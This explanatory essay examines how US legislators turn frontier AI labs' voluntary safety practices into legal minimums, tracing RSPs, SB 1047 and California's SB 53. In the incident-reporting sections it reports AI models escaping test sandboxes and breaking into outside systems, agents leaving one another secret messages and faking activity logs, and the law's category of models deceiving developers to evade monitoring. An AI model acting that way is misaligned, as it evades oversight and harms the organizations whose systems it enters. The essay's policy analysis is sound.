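# Using safety-focused labs' own practices as the minimum for frontier AI law

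## What do frontier labs already do, and what does it mean to make it a legal minimum?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Starting in 2023, they adopted safety practices that no American law required. They published documents on how they would handle severe risks, released reports alongside new models and disclosed some of their accidents. Anthropic also set up channels for its staff to report breaches. Some campaigners and legislators in the United States now write bills that would turn a safety-focused company's existing practices into a legal minimum, or floor, which every large developer must meet and may exceed. They reason that if one company already does something, no other company can call it impossible.

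Legislators mostly define frontier developers by size. The laws in California and New York cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American, European and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS. In most US frontier bills, "catastrophic risk" means a risk of more than about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a listed cause such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

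### The practices

The central practice is the safety framework, a company's published account of how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded them against risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

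A full framework, on their account, has four parts. The company identifies how its models could cause a disaster. It sets the most risk it will accept and picks measurable signs that a model is approaching that limit. It names its safeguards in advance. And it specifies who makes decisions and who checks them. The central rule is that if tests show a model has reached a given level of dangerous ability, safeguards of a given strength must be working. If the company cannot supply them, it stops developing or deploying the model until it can. Most published frameworks fall short of this ideal and leave much of it vague.

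A real threshold makes this more concrete. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, one threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. For such models Anthropic plans to keep at least the protections it calls ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level"). These include:

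- classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what goes into and comes out of the model, with exemptions for trusted users
- continual attempts to break the safeguards, by the company's own testers and by outsiders who collect a bounty for each flaw
- security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone would need in order to run a copy

Alongside this plan, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for this threshold but does not guarantee it, and it declines to commit unilaterally to its industry-wide recommendations in general. The first RSP was stricter in form. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to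 pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. A legislator who wants to copy Anthropic's practice therefore has to decide which text to use and from which year.

A system card is the report a company publishes with a model, describing its abilities, testing and safeguards. In the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that the models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Since February 2026, the company has also committed to issuing risk reports every three to six months, rather than with each release. These cover all its public models and some that only its staff can use, and they must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its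 case on misaligned models as a chain of numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and then lists ways the case could fail.

Incident reporting is a looser practice. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes similar disclosures by OpenAI and Meta. In September 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that top AI companies were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of those may be trivial, but where reporting is voluntary, the company decides which ones to disclose to the public. A statute removes that choice by defining the "critical safety incidents" that a developer must report to the government and by setting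 a deadline. The claim that labs "already do it" also looks weakest for incident reporting, which CSIS lists among the measures that most of the legislation contains but that do not necessarily appear in the industry's joint pledges or in the model rules Anthropic has proposed to legislators.

Anthropic promises staff a way to report possible breaches of the RSP, anonymously if they wish, with a choice of recipients that includes an executive outside the responsible officer's chain of command. It also promises to investigate reports, update its board every quarter, protect those who report from retaliation, and not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026 it published a revised reporting policy that added more channels and a route for informal questions. Even with a good internal hotline, the company judges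 complaints about itself, whereas whistleblower law protects an employee who goes to the government.

The same difficulty arises with third-party audits, which can check either whether a developer follows its framework or whether it keeps risk acceptable. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the RSP's main procedures. The policy expressly excludes substantive outcomes from that review, so a company could pass such a review by faithfully following a poor framework. Anthropic relies on outside reviewers of its risk reports to assess the substance, but it must engage them only in certain cases, chiefly when a report covers very capable models and the public version omits important information.

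### What companies have promised governments

Companies have also made promises jointly, at the request of governments. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set the eight out as follows:

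1. Have insiders and outsiders attack models in search of dangers, known as red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Help people recognize AI-generated content, for instance through watermarks.
6. Report publicly on models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses.
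7. Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies' original commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force, so the commitments were, at least in form, a placeholder for law.

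The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed around a summit in Seoul in May 2024, added a safety framework to what companies had already promised. CSIS counts 20 signatories. Each agreed to assess its models' risks, mitigate them, secure its systems, and publish a framework describing all this. The commitments do not cover whistleblowers. The twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded all came from companies that published after Seoul or had revised an earlier text by then, so the summit roughly marks when such frameworks went from one company's practice to an industry's.

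On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the newest pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. According to Mascellino, it calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models in training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. For now, Trump calls them morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of safety failures.

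None of these pledges carries a penalty, and companies have kept the earlier ones unevenly. Within days of the 2023 commitments, Senator Richard Blumenthal called them "insufficient without new laws." Axios observed at the time that technology companies had long offered voluntary promises to head off bills they disliked, and that the bills then died. Such promises can make a law look unnecessary, but campaigners who draft laws from existing practice try to use them as evidence that a law is feasible.

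### From promise to duty

To make a lab practice a legal minimum, the drafter chooses one that at least one leading lab follows, requires it of every large developer, and sets a penalty for failing to comply. This has already happened with the publication of safety frameworks. Anthropic began publishing one in 2023, and others followed. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. GovAI, a research center, considers company frameworks a foundation of New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act as well.

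A bill could truthfully be described as based on industry practice whether it required what at least one company does or only what all of them do. The choice matters because Stelling and colleagues found that no single company had adopted all the best commitments among its peers. A bill that took each duty from whichever company did it best would therefore require more than any company does, while a bill limited to what all of them do would require rather little.

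Legislators must also decide how much of a practice to copy. They could write Anthropic's weapons threshold into a statute, or they could require each developer to set and publish its own thresholds. The laws in California and New York lean heavily toward disclosure. Under such a law, two companies with very different thresholds can both comply, because the law requires a framework but doesn't require it to be good. Companies fill their frameworks with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", and the threat of a fine for breaking its own framework gives a company some reason to add more of them.

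### Minimum, maximum and safe harbor

Legislators can put the same practice to quite different legal uses. For example, if they make publishing a system card with each new model a legal minimum, every large developer must do so, but a company may publish more and another legislature may require more.

If the card is the legal maximum, or ceiling, no state or agency may demand anything beyond it. In the United States, a ceiling would usually come from preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. According to CSIS, the Trump administration's March 2026 recommendations aim for a light-touch national framework that preempts existing and future state AI laws. One federal statute could easily set both a minimum and a maximum by requiring all developers to publish a card and forbidding states to ask for anything else. A company that already publishes one would have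 little extra work to do and could benefit greatly from the limit on state requirements.

A safe harbor would give a developer that published its card a defense, partial or complete, if someone sued it or a regulator pursued it over harm the model caused. The nearest thing in current frontier AI law is probably the EU's Code of Practice. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a developer can demonstrate compliance with its AI Act obligations by signing the code, which requires it to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. That still falls well short of protecting the developer from injured people's claims. A weak practice does limited damage as a minimum, because others can build on it. It does much more as a maximum, which stops others from asking for better, or as a safe harbor, which excuses a company that did no better.

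### The two claims at issue

Supporters of the tactic claim that opponents cannot credibly call a bill unworkable if its requirements come from labs' existing practices. Stelling and colleagues make the general argument that one company's commitment to a measure is evidence against the view that the measure is impractical or premature. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applies the same idea to company strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows by example that responsible practices are possible and other companies come under pressure to match them.

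Anthropic's use of a practice shows that it is possible for a company with Anthropic's staff, money and business model, in a form that the company can revise if it turns out badly. A rival may still be unable to do the same under threat of a fine. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the White House commitments suited some signatories poorly, since companies that mostly do not develop models had promised to guard model weights. Opponents can also object on grounds other than feasibility, such as a patchwork of differing state laws.

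Critics can argue instead that the tactic ties the law to what industry chooses to volunteer. This is called anchoring, the tendency of a law's content to stay near the practice it was drafted from. CSIS gives some reason for concern. It found that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed, and it describes the most widely accepted measures as a "minimum common denominator" among the parties. But ambitious bills might have failed wherever their drafters had started, so this pattern doesn't establish that anchoring was the cause. CSIS also thinks that governments and companies shaped each other's rules, with many of the same people working on both. The practices that legislators copied came partly from pledges that governments had sought.

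Labs' practices also change over time. In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles, including embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access like an employee's) and limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps toward following them voluntarily. At the end of the month the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Basing the legal minimum on such a company's practices could make the law stricter over time, but only if legislators update it when the company adopts new practices.

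## Why did legislators start from what labs already do?

The idea of basing law on company frameworks is about as old as the frameworks. It came from ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR. In September 2023, the month Anthropic released its RSP, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argued for such policies and described how they might inform regulation. In that scenario, more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within months. Outsiders would compare and criticize the policies while the companies worked out the practical details by following them. Regulators would eventually have several field-tested policies to start from and experienced people to hire. METR didn't think regulators should simply copy the policies, since outsiders would probably want higher safety standards than developers had set for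 themselves.

Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind RSPs, gave more political reasons. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023), he argued that existing practices would give legislators information they could use to justify a law, and would make serious precautions seem legitimate. He admitted that he was no policy expert. He also wrote that the public should demand more safety than developers were likely to volunteer, and that he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder.

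Dario Amodei made the argument to governments that November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) called RSPs a prototype for regulation. He hoped governments would build testing and auditing regimes from the best elements of each company's framework. He did not want Anthropic's own policy written literally into law, because it was a first attempt and almost certainly flawed.

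By September 2024, Holden Karnofsky had given the argument a rough timetable in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment is a promise that, like the central rule of a safety framework, ties safeguards to dangerous abilities. His main example is a model that could coach a malicious person, college-educated but without special expertise, through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The promise takes effect once the model would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

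Karnofsky thought such promises could appeal to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Someone who expects AI to gain the dangerous ability soon can expect strong safeguards soon, while a skeptic expects the promise to require little more than some tests. He imagined a year or two of voluntary commitments, then formal industry standards and outside audits, and regulation in perhaps two years, based on whatever had proved practical. Until then, he thought it was too early for governments to prescribe particular commitments. He wrote that the law should ultimately be stricter than the rules developers would set for themselves.

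These advocates were a small, closely connected group. METR thanks Karnofsky for help with its framing, and in *We're Not Ready* Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. The advocates' agreement is therefore weak evidence that the plan was sound. But they consistently described the same plan, in which legislators would start from company frameworks and then go beyond them.

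### An early objection

Simeon Campos, who had worked on AI standards in European and international bodies, thought the frameworks were a bad place to start. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, posted under the username simeon_c (2023), he argued that risk management is meant to show that a risk is below an acceptable level, and that someone first has to define that level by likelihood and severity. In nuclear power, for example, the US regulator expects a reactor design to suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic's RSP had no comparable number. It called some accident risks unlikely without indicating how unlikely, and it had no systematic procedure for finding risks the company hadn't thought of.

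Campos proposed that every RSP open with a disclaimer saying that the company had adopted the policy voluntarily while racing its competitors, that nobody could show it was sufficient, and that governments should not implement it as public policy. The company would then point readers to rules it did consider sufficient. A commenter on Christiano's post complained more bluntly that RSPs support regulatory capture, in which an industry ends up controlling its own regulation. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of Anthropic's policy with British government guidance by the think tank IAPS, was milder in its criticism. IAPS wanted a government or industry body to standardize the risk thresholds, and noted that the policy barely mentioned telling governments about risks.

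Campos's assessment of the frameworks' quality has held up well, judging by the grades Stelling and colleagues gave them two years later. But he didn't have a finished alternative. He conceded that many specialists consider the general international standards weak, and that adapting them to general-purpose AI would take a lot of work. A legislator who wanted strict rules in 2024 would have had to write the standard into the bill or set up an agency to write it.

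### Bills that started from the risk

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, that would create a new agency to regulate AI. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2024) goes through the bill clause by clause. The agency would sort AI systems into four tiers of concern. Developers of low-concern systems would face no restrictions. Anyone training a medium-concern system, initially defined as one that used at least 10²⁴ computing operations, would have to register the plan in advance, test the system every month and stop training if it scored 80% on any of certain benchmarks. Developers of high-concern systems would need four separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and deployment. The bill also provided for criminal liability and for emergency powers against imminent threats.

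Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called this an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint." Mowshowitz was far more sympathetic to the bill and thought Duffield's camp says this kind of thing about every bill. But he too disliked the permits, because officials would score each application against loose criteria, so a company could spend a fortune on a system without knowing what it needed to do to release it. Officials could also favor insiders. Nobody could answer these objections by pointing to a company that already worked this way, because no company had ever applied for such a permit.

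California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was more moderate, but it too began partly with worries about the technology. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* recounts that someone asked the blogger's ex-girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator. Months later she heard that the senator had taken her explanation seriously and was thinking hard about how to help.

Wiener did borrow from the labs. His bill required each covered developer to write and follow a safety and security protocol, which was close to an RSP, and METR's 2023 page had already cited a California state senator's press release that discussed responsible scaling. But he surrounded the protocol with duties and penalties that no company had taken on:

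- Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to shut it down fully.
- A developer could not release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.
- If a violation led to serious harm, the state attorney general could sue for penalties that rose with the cost of the computing used in training.
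- Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to identify any customer buying enough to train a covered model, and had to be able to cut that customer off.

Legislators also had much less lab practice to borrow from at the time. When Wiener introduced the bill, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only major developers with detailed public frameworks, and OpenAI labeled its own a beta version. Google DeepMind published its framework that May, the same month as the Seoul commitments. A bill that mainly required companies to publish their frameworks would have been a much stranger idea in early 2024 than a year later.

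### The fight over SB 1047

Meta, Google, OpenAI, some investors and several of California's members of Congress opposed the bill. Many of them worried about open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can't recall downloaded copies, and critics feared it would be responsible for whatever other people did with them. Legislators responded by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control. Other opponents thought the costs would reach startups, or that regulators did not yet know enough about testing to enforce standards.

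OpenAI and others also argued that Congress should handle the matter. Wiener said he too would prefer a strong federal law but did not expect one. *The Tech Industry Is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* recounts that he had met the same objection when he wrote California's net neutrality law. He said the telecom companies insisted on federal action while making it impossible for Congress to act.

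In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It mainly asked them to replace most enforcement before any harm with liability afterwards, so that a court could consider the quality of a developer's protocol if a catastrophe happened. It also asked them to drop the proposed state agency for frontier models and the duties on cloud companies, and to narrow whistleblower protections. Amodei later explained his "mixed feelings" in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. He thought the bill's central idea was good, but that its precise tests would be too rigid and would soon be out of date.

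The legislature accepted much of this. Its August amendments removed the new agency, as Fortune (2024) reported. They also greatly narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred, although the attorney general could still ask a court for an order. According to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), Anthropic still objected to the duties on cloud companies, the short deadlines for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections that it thought people could abuse. Even so, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the burdens would probably be manageable if officials used good judgment, and that the bill's benefits, mainly openness with the public about safety and a push for companies to invest in reducing risk, likely outweighed its costs.

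Both houses passed the amended bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. His veto message objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the public could get a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. These objections are a poor guide to what he would accept, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies only to very large models from very large companies. The differences were how much the state demanded of those companies and who had advised the governor.

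In a post on X on December 7, 2026, Amodei wrote that the original bill could never have become law. The veto partly supports this. If Newsom wouldn't sign SB 1047 after legislators had removed the agency and softened the enforcement, he would hardly have signed the stricter version, and California's legislature has not overridden a veto in decades. But the state Senate had passed a stricter version by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, so plenty of legislators were willing to vote for it. The amendments that Anthropic asked for also did not win the governor over, which makes it hard to defend them as concessions needed to get a law. Amodei is also judging a fight in which his own company took part. Shortly after the veto, Anthropic wrote that it had been positive about SB 1047 overall, but that the bill had failed to win over "a critical mass of stakeholders."

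SB 1047's official sponsors were three advocacy groups: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Wiener presented it as a light-touch bill that asked large labs to do the safety testing they had already promised to do. That description had some merit. After Newsom vetoed the bill, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that many companies had agreed to test their models before release, but no law required it. Wiener was therefore already using companies' promises to argue for the bill, although he had not limited it to them. In response to the veto, he praised the labs' commitments but said that voluntary promises from industry are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public.

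Both accounts can be true. The bill needed only Newsom's signature to become law, but he may never have been willing to sign it. Either way, Wiener needed his next bill to be one that Newsom would sign.

### The new template

Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he would consult experts on workable guardrails. He put three people in charge: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticized SB 1047 that summer; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The group released a draft in March 2025 and took public comments (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the final version, was published on June 17 (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025).

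They did not endorse any bill. Their main recommendation was that the state should get information out of companies before deciding how much more to demand. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) lists the subjects on which they thought developers should be open with the public:

- risks and how the developer reduces them
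- cybersecurity practices
- tests of abilities and risks before deployment
- effects after release
- how the developer obtains its training data

Only the first three overlap heavily with what a safety framework and a system card already contain. Of the other two, leading developers are especially reluctant to disclose training data. Bommasani and colleagues also recommended outside assessment of risks, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for developers to report harmful events to the government. Their report lent credibility to disclosure as the core of a law, but it also gave legislators reasons to ask for more than the labs were disclosing.

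The second source of the template was Anthropic, which changed its proposals considerably between the veto and the following summer. In October 2024, its *The case for targeted regulation* repeated that RSPs were a prototype for regulation and urged governments to act within eighteen months. Anthropic argued from its own experience that a company could comply with such a policy and stay competitive, which is the core of the claim that a law based on existing practice is workable. It wanted any law to be simple, to make developers publish their frameworks and test results, with some way to check their accuracy, and to give developers a reason to make the frameworks good, because otherwise "companies could simply declare very weak safety and security practices." To create that incentive, Anthropic suggested that regulators could name the threats a framework must address, set the standards it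 must meet, or hold a company to account if its framework was obviously worse than the best in the industry.

In July 2025 the company published a specific proposal, which it summarized in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). The law would cover only the largest developers, for instance those with annual revenue of around $100 million or annual research or capital spending of around $1 billion. Each would have to:

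- write a "Secure Development Framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces unreasonable risks, including those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from AI systems acting autonomously against their developers' intentions
- publish the framework, with sensitive details removed, and certify that it was following it
- publish a system card when it deployed a model, and update the card after any substantial revision

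It would also be illegal for a developer to lie about whether it was following its framework. Anthropic reasoned that existing whistleblower protections would then cover an employee who exposed such a lie, because the employee would be reporting a violation of law.

Anthropic openly described the Secure Development Framework as akin to its own RSP, and noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar policies. It argued that a law requiring what these companies already did would make their practices standard across the industry and prevent companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful. The second reason is stronger, since companies are most likely to withdraw a voluntary disclosure when it becomes embarrassing or expensive. But a requirement to publish a framework doesn't stop a company from weakening it.

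This was a much smaller request than the one from October. It dropped most of the second aim, making the frameworks good. Developers would certify their own compliance and would have no duty to report incidents. Anthropic now warned that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because testing methods go out of date within months. It left room for the requirements to develop as experts came to agree on best practices, and suggested that the disclosures would help policymakers decide whether more regulation was needed. Politics may partly explain why Anthropic asked for less. The House of Representatives had passed a ban on state AI regulation in May, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 only days before Anthropic published its proposal.

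Two days later, on July 9, Wiener amended SB 53, an existing bill that dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The amended bill would also require the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations and to report critical safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. The publication duties closely resemble Anthropic's proposal, but Wiener's staff probably didn't simply copy it in only two days. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, published by his office, instead credits the governor's working group, which was also the more useful source to cite to Newsom. The incident reporting requirement fits that account, since the working group had recommended it and Anthropic had not.

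Two of SB 53's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047. This time their bill created no new liability for harms caused by AI, as Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that September, when the bill was on Newsom's desk.

In both press releases, Wiener's office noted that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments to test their models and adopt safety protocols, and said that "SB 53 codifies these voluntary commitments". The July release links to the commitments from Seoul. The signatories had promised to publish frameworks, and the bill made this a duty. They had also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set, but Wiener's office listed no such duty among the bill's provisions.

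## What does California's SB 53 turn into law, and what does it add?

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and companies have had to comply since it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Some accounts give the wrong date for the law, perhaps because parts of the state's own work start later. Johnson (2025) reported on the news site CalMatters that the state's first annual report on safety incidents would come in 2027.

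In the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that some developers' reporting was too inconsistent or too thin to protect the public. It concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardized. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says much of the law codifies what major companies already claimed to do. That description is about right for the published framework and the report on each new model, but less accurate for the other duties.

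### Who has to comply

Under SB 53, anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations is a "frontier developer". The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can cross the threshold by continuing to train an older model. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies qualify.

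Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish basic facts about a new model, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments, tell the state about risks from models they use internally, and give staff an anonymous way to report problems.

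The penalty clause also applies only to large developers. A startup that trained a big enough model would have several legal duties but would face no fine under SB 53 for ignoring them. An employee who suffered retaliation could still sue the startup.

### The published framework

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The document has to describe how the company approaches:

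- using national and international standards and industry best practices
- setting thresholds for dangerous abilities and testing models against them
- choosing safeguards in light of the results
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting the weights of unreleased models
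- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- governing itself so that all this happens
- managing risks from internal use, including from a model that gets around oversight

Much of this list resembles what companies had already agreed to in the Seoul commitments. The larger change is that the law now requires developers to follow their own frameworks. Until 2026, a developer that broke its framework mainly risked bad publicity, and now it also risks a fine.

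SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it approaches the use of third parties for assessments, so a developer that wrote that it seldom uses them would apparently comply. Brookings overstates this duty when it writes that frameworks must include independent assessments. Legislators dropped an audit requirement that was in an earlier version of the bill.

### The report on each new model

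Leading labs were already publishing system cards before SB 53, which requires developers to publish a "transparency report" by the day they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give the release date, the model's supported languages and output types, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to follow their framework.

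A system card that contains this information counts as the report, so a company that already published thorough cards had little extra to do. The law mainly adds a deadline and a requirement to keep publishing.

Legislators borrowed Anthropic's practices but required less detail than the company wanted. When it endorsed the bill that September, Anthropic (2025) wrote that developers should have to say more about their tests and safeguards. The law only encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these reports.

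Developers may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must generally describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. A model used only by a company's own staff needs no public report, however capable it is, because the law defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it.

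### Risks from internal use

SB 53 partly fills that gap with a confidential report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose and report to the office, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The office accepts these summaries through the portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The public has no right to see them under the state's public records law.

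The requirement to report regularly to the government about internal models is one of SB 53's clearer additions. In its endorsement, Anthropic wrote that the bill's requirements would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed, but it gave only its RSP and system cards as examples and did not mention any such report. Anthropic committed to periodic public risk reports, which cover some internal models, only in February 2026, after the law had taken effect. SB 53 may have contributed to that decision, although the company could have been planning the reports anyway.

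How much the duty requires depends on how much a company chooses to assess. A developer that rarely studies the risks of its internal models will have little to summarize, unless its framework commits it to study them more.

### Incident reports

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports. This duty is largely new, because voluntary disclosure had no deadlines and no common definition of an incident.

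Four kinds of event count:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behavior.

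The fourth is unusual because it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. In a press release, Senator Scott Wiener's office called it a world first and gave the example of a model that, during routine testing, lies about how well its safeguards against helping with bioweapons are working. The office also listed "major cyber-attacks" and "loss of model control" as reportable incidents, but left out the law's conditions about injury or catastrophe.

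Those conditions mattered within seven months, when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned of the attack because the companies disclosed it voluntarily, which was more than the law required.

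The state's reading is clearly right for the first three categories, if nobody was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The fourth is more debatable. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing for hacking. METR later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Someone could argue that this was deception meant to defeat monitoring, but they would also have to show that it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. That would be hard to prove because the attack's apparent aim was to steal the answers to a test.

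The 15 days also start only when the company discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring has longer to report. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposal would require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted that the legislative session was almost over, so the changes might not pass in time.

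From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish combined, anonymized information from developers' incident reports once a year. The public won't see the reports themselves, and Johnson points out that readers won't be able to tell which models were involved.

### Whistleblowers and false statements

Before SB 53, a lab's promise not to punish staff who raised safety concerns was company policy. The law now bans frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

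The law strengthens the employee's position in court. An employee who shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, for example, wins unless the company proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can also make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees.

SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give anyone who files a report monthly updates on the investigation. They must also share reports with officers and directors every quarter, but not with any officer or director accused in the report. Anthropic's own channel is quite similar, including the quarterly updates for its board.

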